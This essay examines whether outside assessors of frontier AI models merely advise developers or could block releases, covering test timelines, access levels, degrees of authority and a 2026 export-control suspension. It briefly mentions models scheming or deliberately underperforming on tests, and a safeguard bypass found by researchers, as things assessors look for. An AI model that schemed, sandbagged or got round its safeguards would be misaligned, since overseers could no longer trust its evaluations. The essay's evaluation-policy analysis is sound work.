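# External Assessors and the Release of Frontier AI Models: Advising or Deciding

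## Who assesses a frontier model and who decides to release it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models, and each decides for itself when to release a new one. Before deciding, they often let outsiders test the model or review the company's own assessment of its risks. These external assessors may work for non-profits, commercial firms or government institutes. Their role is mostly advisory, and the developer can release the model regardless of what they report.

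In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. How much the evaluator's findings should influence the decision to release a model is a separate and harder question.

### From training to release

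A new model can do damage before anyone decides to release it, because the company uses it internally first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, distinguishes research, when the model runs in sealed-off computing environments, from internal deployment to employees and external deployment to customers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's messaging system and source code.

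The developer's own staff run the first model evaluations, which test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what it will do once someone gets round its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that the usual procedure has two stages. Internal teams first check whether the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of skill that could contribute to severe harm, such as by substantially helping someone develop a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

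OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates the first stage. OpenAI initially thought the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction. The rating required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. Testing and fixing tend to alternate before a release decision, in a cycle that Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR.

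OpenAI's staff write a capabilities report and a safeguards report that inform the deployment decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A Safety Advisory Group of in-house safety leaders can recommend release, ask for stronger protection or advise a delay, but the trade site AiNews reported that the company's leadership makes the final decision.

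The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a more detailed procedure. The company's experts draft a Risk Report that covers its models, the threats they might pose and the safeguards in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to appoint directors. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the company's case rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

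Developers often release a model in steps. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and planned to extend access to all approved customers of the same programme over the following weeks. Developers continue monitoring after release. Anthropic, for instance, pays outsiders who find ways round its safeguards and collects intelligence on attempted misuse.

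### How late outsiders enter

Most outside testers see a model shortly before launch. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that they often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess Astra. It narrowed the scope of its assessment but received only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

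What fits into such a window depends on the kind of test. In the AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's testers sorted their work into three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual attempts to draw out a model's abilities and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests can take several weeks. Experts probe the model at length, and the testers may run trials of whether people carry out a dangerous task better with its help.

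A tester with 10 to 14 days can finish the automated tests and perhaps the standard ones, but will rarely have time for the elevated tests, which the Institute reserves for models that show a large jump in capability or have already produced worrying results. To save time, the Institute writes its tests and draft reports before a model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version, but researchers do not yet know how similar the two versions must be.

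Some assessors also object to testing at the end of development because it cannot catch behaviour that appears only during training or while employees use the model, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both announced embedded assessments in autumn 2026, in which outsiders work with internal systems and staff.

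External assessors who review documents may start later than those who run tests. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive a Risk Report within one week of its submission to the board, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive approves the report before the board sees it, so the formal review comes after the decision it concerns, although trusted outsiders will usually have given informal feedback on the draft. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the external review before the board's own, and may require this later. Risk Reports are issued every three to six months rather than with each release, so a reviewer may be commenting on a model that customers have used for weeks.

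### The assessors and what they deliver

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, estimated in an NPR interview that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Independent research organisations, many of them non-profits, do much of the testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures whether models can carry out AI research and other long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. These organisations deliver test results and often a written report, which some publish in full on their own websites. Otherwise readers depend on the system card, the document a developer issues with a new model, and system cards can give little detail about how a tester reached a result.

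Commercial firms sell specialised work. Security companies try to break into a developer's systems and report the vulnerabilities they find. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is to help OpenAI debug training runs. The article says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish them. The consulting firm Accenture has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

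Government institutes can draw on knowledge of national security that private testers lack. The best known is the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gives feedback to the developer, keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test, and publishes selected results. It also shares its findings with ministers and officials. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

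### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Sorting assessors by employer hides a difference in what they do. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". Assessors generate facts when they run tests and report the results. They analyse evidence when they work out what existing facts, most of them from the developer, imply about the risk.

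In an early study, for example, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This was a new fact about the models, but it does not show how much closer anyone has come to making a weapon.

The release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI let anyone download, is an example of the second. OpenAI's staff tried to retrain the model to be highly capable in biology or cybersecurity, to find out whether a malicious user could do so. Repeating the experiment would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results and make recommendations, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Shlegeris puts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models in the same category, along with an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument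 that a model was incapable of scheming.

He doubts that one organisation should do both jobs. They require different skills, and he expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the facts that matter in the most dangerous period, with the company reporting the rest, so an analyst who weighs the whole case would be far removed from any single test. He also thinks a security team that attempts a break-in gains little from being in the same organisation as the people who write the overall assessment. However, he classes METR's own Frontier Risk Report as both, which shows that the combination is at least possible.

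The Frontier Model Forum labels the work of outsiders differently. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's work, "robustness" means testing the model by independent methods, and "supplementation" means lending the developer expertise or staff. Confirmation falls on both sides of Shlegeris's line, since it includes both re-running the developer's tests and reading its argument for gaps. The Forum acknowledges that each activity misses some problems. A review of test designs will not reveal errors in their implementation, and a review of documents shows how safeguards should work, but they may perform differently under attack.

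The distinction matters for release decisions because the two kinds of assessor can disagree with a developer about different things. A tester can show that a safeguard fails, but a reviewer who has read the entire case is much better placed to contest the developer's judgement about whether that failure makes the model too dangerous to sell.

### Where the advisory role came from

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where several countries and leading companies agreed to collaborate on testing new models. Three months later, AISI said that it was "not a regulator" but provided "a secondary check", and that it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" by the companies whose systems it evaluated (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and it did not aim to designate any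 system as safe.

The AI Safety Institute gave scientific reasons. Evaluation had virtually no established standards, the tests covered only selected risks, and the Institute lacked the capacity to examine every model. It did not argue that developers know their business better and should therefore decide. In *Early lessons*, an account of its first year of testing, the Institute again held that the science was too young for independent evaluations to work as certification. It also described a more ambitious aim of setting capability thresholds, each tied to test results specified in advance, that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk". An argument from immature science can stop applying as the science improves, and the Institute evidently expected test results to be linked more closely to action eventually.

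### Outside assessment in the developers' own rules

The industry has kept outside assessors in an advisory role and made that role more permanent. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety work and corporate governance. Its report describes what member firms do or have considered, in permissive language under which developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Google belongs to the Forum, so the description also covers Google DeepMind.

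Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", which leaves the company to judge what is appropriate. However, the policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the published version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases and must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic (2026) added both powers in April. Reviewers state whether they disagree with the report's key claims, and they may publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

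OpenAI's language is looser. It has written that outsiders are well placed to review its methods "in certain contexts", and in September 2026 it published seven principles for assessors, including one that there should be time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI began to rewrite the framework behind these statements in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties in California and the European Union.

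Anthropic also wrote in its policy that the best way to put its safety recommendations into practice across the industry is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate. No such body governs Anthropic's releases today. If a reviewer concludes that the remaining risk is too high and the chief executive thinks it acceptable, the reviewer may publish the disagreement, but the rules on external review do not require the company to hold the model back or even to reply. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to judge that a model is ready.

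## What separates advising from deciding

Rules stricter than Anthropic's could let an outside reviewer demand an answer, delay the release or stop it. Saying that assessors should "determine" a release could mean any of these.

### Six degrees of authority

The degrees below differ in what the developer may lawfully do after an adverse finding, meaning a reason not to release the model as planned. A statute, a regulator's order or a contract with the assessor can impose these limits. Each hypothetical example begins a few days before launch, when an outside tester reports that it has bypassed the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

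| Degree | What the developer may still lawfully do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with no duty attached | Release at once, without reading the finding | The developer launches on schedule and never replies. |
| Duty to consider | Release once a responsible person has examined the finding; it owes no explanation | The head of safety reads the report, disagrees and lets the launch go ahead. |
| Duty to give reasons | Release once it has recorded how it used the finding or why it did not follow it | The developer writes that its checks on customers make up for the weakness, and launches. |
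| Hold | Release when a fixed period ends or a stated condition is met, even if the assessor still objects | The launch waits 20 business days, or until a repeat test shows that the repair works. |
| Veto | Keep the model back or submit a changed version; it may not release this one unless the holder of the veto relents | The holder refuses, and the developer retrains the model or abandons it. |
| Full control | Only what the controlling body directs | The body orders a release to hospitals alone, with safeguards of its own choosing, although the developer would rather not sell the model. |

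Most outside testing today is advisory. OpenAI describes the independent tests of GPT-5 as a supplement to the tests it runs under its own framework. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump, who signed the September 2026 accord with the companies' leaders, has encouraged the industry to police itself.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends somewhat more. It proposes making a named senior employee accountable for reviewing the findings, which amounts to a duty to consider them. The developer would also publish a follow-up report saying which recommendations it intends to adopt. This comes close to a duty to give reasons, but the report need not explain why the developer rejected the others. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to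 give their reasons for proceeding with a release (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

A duty to consider an assessor's advice is hard to enforce by itself, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company weighed the advice and rejected it or never read the report. Requiring written reasons for the rejection gives outsiders something to check, but a company willing to defend its decision with a weak argument can still release the model.

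A hold and a veto both block a release when used, but they differ in whether the block can end without its holder's consent. Real cases can be hard to classify. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). While the models were offline, the company worked with the Department of Commerce and CAISI and built a classifier, a separate program that detects prompts linked to the bypass and redirects them to an older model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Tech Portal's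 *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

The controls worked like a hold, since they ended after Anthropic had dealt with a specific fault. But if the government was free to keep them in place anyway, they were a veto that it later withdrew. In either case, the Amazon researchers had no authority over Anthropic, and their finding stopped the model only because a government with the power to do so acted on it.

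Some American politicians want a legal veto over the release of AI models. Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). If the agency does nothing, a developer can release a model under a power to block but not under a prior-approval rule.

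### Capability, risk and acceptability

A release decision depends on what the model can do, how much harm is likely to result, and whether that much harm is acceptable. An assessor can have a binding say on one of these questions and none on the others.

In a simplified example from Ziosi and colleagues, a moderately resourced cybercrime gang targets small and medium-sized firms, using a model to harvest email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages. A tester can measure how well the model does each of these tasks. To estimate the risk, someone must also work out how many gangs would use the model, how often its safeguards would stop them and how much more money their victims would lose. Testing cannot settle whether society should accept those losses for the sake of the model's benefits, because that is a value judgement.

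Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A tester who sees only the model therefore cannot tell how large the risk is. Outsiders with more access can at least try to estimate it, whether or not a release is planned. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when models are publicly released.

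Someone has to set the standard for acceptable risk. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas each AI developer largely sets its own limits. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that everyone bears these risks, so private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". They want government, academia and civil society to help set the limits. This is a good argument for public authority over the standard, but a weak one for giving that authority to a private testing firm, which has no better mandate than the developer to accept risks on the public's behalf.

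A specialist's assessment also covers only part of a model's total risk. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem how to combine cyber, biological and other risks into one judgement, and whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic built a defence against the bypass but disputed how much danger the bypass added. The company said that in its own tests other leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws and write similar attacks. It also objected to the standard, arguing that if every isolated bypass led to a withdrawal, companies would find it extremely difficult to release frontier models at all. The outside researchers had answered the question about capability, but the government overrode Anthropic on how serious the risk was and whether it was acceptable.

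A contract could make an outside assessor's findings about a model's capabilities binding while leaving the release decision to the developer. For example, it could require the developer to use the assessor's biology result in its risk report and forbid it to substitute its own. If the assessor found that the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer could not claim otherwise. It could still argue that its safeguards keep the danger low, or that the remaining danger is worth accepting, and release the model.

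### Formal and real authority

A developer can be legally free to ignore a finding but unable to do so in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The person with better information tends to have real authority. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and their aims are similar enough, she does better to accept his proposal than to risk picking something worse.

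Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects on her behalf. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Each can raise the probability by spending effort. An informed principal chooses her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* is above 0 and at most 1, and measures how well the agent's choice serves her interests. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The principal can therefore expect

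*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The agent has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, his recommendation settles the matter 72% of the time, although she has the right to decide every time.

Here the developer is the principal and the assessor is the agent. Suppose a specialist laboratory reports that a model helps novices carry out a dangerous biological procedure, and the developer has no staff who could repeat the trial. The developer is entitled to set the report aside, but it has no better information to use instead. If it believes the laboratory is competent and broadly shares its aims, it will probably follow the laboratory's recommendation, and the laboratory will have controlled the decision without having the right to make it.

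The effect depends on the kind of evidence. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it immediately and at no cost, and soft if it cannot. A prompt that defeats a safeguard is close to hard information, since the developer's staff can try it themselves. A result from a confidential government test is soft, and so is an expert's impression that the model was concealing its abilities. The developer has to treat these as suggestions and decide how much to trust whoever makes them.

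The comparison is imperfect. In the theoretical model, an uninformed principal does nothing, because a blind choice could turn out very badly. A developer with a finished AI model and a launch date may well release it anyway, so a warning it cannot check will stop it only if it fears the danger more than the delay. The assessor may also know more than the developer only about capability. The developer usually knows more about its own safeguards and customers, and so about much of the risk.

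A veto is worth little if its holder doesn't know enough to use it. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the documents arrive, and who are then usually forced to approve them. An assessor with four days, as SecureBio had for Astra, could find itself in the same position even if the law allowed it to refuse. Control over the agenda matters too. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that advises managers can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off. A developer that drafts the risk report and sets the scope of the outside review has a similar advantage over the reviewer.

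The real authority an assessor can gain therefore depends heavily on access. OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November 2026. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

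Formal authority also affects how much people find out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent works harder to inform himself if the principal cannot overrule him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that, paradoxically, the principal may get more out of the agent by staying uninformed, because this commits her not to intervene. By this logic, a binding say on capability would encourage assessors to test more thoroughly. But the model also suggests a drawback to giving them a veto. When aims differ enough, a subordinate may tell his superior less because he worries about what she will do with the information. A developer that faces a veto has the same motive to disclose as little as possible.

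### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer has promised to stop at a capability threshold, and an outside assessor finds that its model has crossed it. The finding binds the developer if the promise is enforceable and makes the assessor's measurement conclusive. In that case, the developer decided what it would accept when it wrote the promise, and the assessor determines only whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer may judge that itself, or may rewrite the threshold afterwards, it still makes the decision and the assessor only advises.

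Most existing promises leave the developer this freedom. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 developers' published policies, some of which have since changed. Most lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards proved insufficient, and the four highest scorers reached only 50% on this criterion. Meta promised to stop, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, which excludes dangers that a rival's model already posed. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. None of the 12 promised to let outsiders write reports without interference.

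Passing a threshold also need not stop a release. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish "tripwires", with outcomes such as "do not release", from ladders, on which each level calls for stronger safeguards. According to Newman and colleagues, Google sped up its work on safeguards when it reported in spring 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. It had already released the model. OpenAI likewise strengthened its safeguards after rating Astra "Critical", then released it. Both companies measured their own models, but on a ladder an outsider's measurement would have had no greater effect. Developers also often leave out a safety margin, which makes results close to the threshold easier to dispute.

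California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what counts as a violation. If releasing a model past the threshold did count, the promise would amount to a hold or a veto, depending on its terms, but the fine would be small for a company with billions in revenue.

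If an assessor publishes the words "do not release" and customers or insurers withdraw, the developer may still lawfully release the model, so the assessor has only given advice. The customers decided what to buy and the insurers decided what to cover. If the developer then cancels the launch, it has decided that going ahead without them is not worthwhile. But if a law or a loan agreement requires the developer to carry insurance, an insurer that refuses cover can block the launch, at least until the developer finds another. Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This makes such pressure plausible, but it does not show that a bad safety report has ever driven away a model's customers.

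An assessor might instead decline to sign a report that the law requires. In Illinois, SB 315 obliges large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. An auditor who finds that the company broke the rules has still performed an audit. An auditor who quits without issuing a report may leave the company in breach, but the clause does not make release conditional on a signed report. The developer therefore decides whether to release the model, and the state decides whether to pursue the missing audit. If a stricter law made a signed report a condition of release, the auditor's refusal would block the launch, though perhaps only until the developer found a more willing auditor.

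In the last case, the assessor has a veto, but the developer chooses an assessor it expects to be lenient. If the assessor approves the model as expected, the developer has in effect decided by choosing that assessor. If the assessor unexpectedly refuses, the veto binds and the assessor has decided. Aghion and Tirole treat the agreement between principal and agent as fixed, but note that a principal could increase it through recruitment, as the developer does here by choosing a sympathetic assessor.

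OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of its assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This gives the company some influence over the assessment, but it does not show that the company has picked lenient people. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings. This rule would remove a reward for leniency, but a developer could still hire someone who was already lenient.

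## Does the assessor's missing information settle who should decide?

One argument for keeping assessors in an advisory role is that they know too little to do more:

1. A good release decision weighs a model's risks against its benefits, and takes account of the planned safeguards, competitors' models and the cost of delay.
2. An external assessor sees only part of this.
3. Whoever sees most should decide.

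The developer sees most, so the developer should decide and the assessor should advise.

Unlike the AI Safety Institute's argument that the science is immature, this one would still hold if the tests improved. An assessor who could measure a model's abilities perfectly would still not know what customers would gain from it or what would be lost by delaying its release a month.

Some assessors have limited information because their job is narrow. An assessor hired to test one biological skill, for example, does not need to see the launch plan.

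### What assessors usually lack

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed published evaluation reports and found several gaps in what outsiders receive:

- The model's inner workings. Assessors can usually send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning, but they cannot examine the computations behind them.
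- The developer's own results. In one evaluation, METR received an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. Outsiders often cannot verify what developers tell them.
- Training data. No frontier developer appeared to have given assessors more than a general outline of what its model had learned from.
- Time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

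Assessors also usually lack commercial information, such as expected revenue, which customers are waiting for the model, and the cost of postponing the launch. The premise that they have only some of the relevant information is therefore true of current practice.

### Risks that benefits cannot offset

Some developers weigh risks against benefits. Ziosi and colleagues cite Meta, which paired its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic, which weighed the two when it set its deployment standards. Other dangerous industries limit some risks regardless of the benefits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, however well the aircraft would sell.

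Someone who applies a limit needs less information than someone who weighs costs and benefits. If the limit for a type of aircraft failure is below one in a million, an inspector who puts its probability at one in a million can reject the aircraft without knowing about the manufacturer's orders. If society set similar limits for AI, an assessor's ignorance of the developer's business would not matter for the risks those limits covered. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is a poor tool for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, because it struggles with harms that nobody can quantify.

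The regulator must have weighed benefits too when setting the limit, as a defender of the advisory role can point out, since a limit of zero would ground every aircraft. But the regulator did this in advance for all aircraft, so the inspector does not have to do it again for each one.

Costs also become relevant again when a risk is below the limit. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these figures, the usual principle is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An assessor who applies this principle has to know what further safeguards would cost, and the developer is the obvious source of that information.

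A more serious difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate a frontier model's risk with anything like this precision. Developers instead use capability thresholds, which largely ignore who would misuse the model and what else would stand in their way. A strict limit on capability would therefore keep some fairly harmless models off the market. That may be justified if the limit is on helping people make biological weapons, but hardly if it is on helping them write spam. So the objection succeeds only for the gravest risks, and for the rest someone still has to weigh the benefits of release.

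Even then, the developer's revenue is a poor measure of the benefit. If a launch is delayed by a month and customers buy a rival's model instead, the developer loses sales that the rival gains. The public loses only the difference in quality between the two models, unless the rival's is also more dangerous. Much of the commercial information that assessors lack is therefore about the developer's interests, which should count only in part when the decision is made for the public.

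### Giving assessors more access

Developers could also give assessors some of the information they lack. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, each including everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters switched on or off | The probability of each word the model might produce; retraining on the assessor's own data; the filters' responses | A full view of the internal computations; retraining towards a goal the assessor defines; direct tests of the filters |
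| Information | Outline of the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; summary of internal tests; safeguards and their performance | Detailed test methods; settings and tools used in deployment | Full internal reports and transcripts; detailed make-up of the training data; the point at which each filter acts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
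| Suitable for | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Large jumps in capability | Very large jumps, especially when the release decision depends on the results |

Deeper access makes a test more accurate. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a tester with AL2 access can read the probability of that answer directly. Retraining can bring out abilities that otherwise stay hidden. With AL3 access, an assessor can also look in the model's internal computations for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. More time and information also reduce false alarms, because testers can recheck a surprising result before reporting it.

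In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues thought that developers could already offer AL2, but no outside evaluator had tried the deepest kind of access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week of access, which is well short of even AL1.

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. An outsider who can read word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and deeper access could help someone steal the model. A list of tricks that defeat its filters would be useful to attackers. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators go without information they need. The British defence think tank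 RUSI published the study with support from Google. It drew on 39 experts and sorted the dangers into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work has ended.

Both papers recommend precautions familiar from other industries, such as temporary accounts and access only to what the task requires. The model can also stay on the developer's servers while outsiders study it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues conclude that such measures can probably contain the risks. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a literature review and expert opinion, since nobody had yet tested the full set of controls with a frontier model.

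*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors in established industries draw extensively on non-public information, which even the best AI assessments do not. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. So most of the ignorance that the argument's second premise attributes to assessors comes from the terms on which they work, and a developer or a legislature could change those terms.

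However, even AL3 includes no sales forecasts, estimates of the benefit to users or figures for the cost of delay. With wider access, assessors would learn much more about the risk and the planned safeguards, but little more about the benefits. A developer could share its forecasts, but it would have a motive to inflate them if higher figures made approval more likely.

The developer also largely controls how much the assessor learns. If ignorance disqualifies assessors from deciding, a developer can keep them in an advisory role by telling them little. Buck Shlegeris discusses the same problem in published safety ratings. If a rater makes a best guess about whatever a company withholds, a company with unusually poor practices gains by withholding information. If the rater assumes the worst, the company can dismiss the rating as uninformed. When AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers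 on safety, gave Google a low security score because the company disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible. A regulator could more easily assume the worst, because a developer that wanted its model approved would have to supply the missing evidence.

### What developers do not know

Developers also lack information, including about their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that if a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on one's own model do little to reduce the total danger.

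To rely on this reasoning, a developer would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not noticeably add to the total risk. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and nobody can infer all of them from a model's behaviour. The third claim may be false even if the first two are true. Bad health advice, for example, does more damage the more people receive it, so a second careless model adds harm even if the first is just as bad. Small increases in risk can also add up as each company compares itself with the last one to lower its standards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

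An assessor that works with several developers may be better placed to make the comparison than any of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Confidentiality would usually prevent such an assessor from telling one developer what it had learned about another, but it could use that knowledge if it made the decision itself, which is a small argument for letting it decide.

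Governments also know things about potential attackers that companies do not. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the American think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, proposes that evaluators consult intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, because classified information may affect whether a model is safe to release. Suppose an agency knows that a terrorist group has obtained a dangerous pathogen but lacks the laboratory skill to grow it. A developer might find that its model can teach this skill and still judge misuse unlikely. The agency would consider misuse much more likely, but might not be free to explain why.

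A developer refused on secret grounds also cannot correct a mistake in the refusal, and the public cannot tell whether the refusal was well founded or political. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an accusation, for turning private evidence into a public conclusion while withholding the facts. The agency still knows little about the model's benefits. There may be no single party that sees most, because the developer knows most about the benefits and its own safeguards, the government may know most about the threat, and a specialist laboratory may know most about a particular capability.

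### The developer's share of the harm

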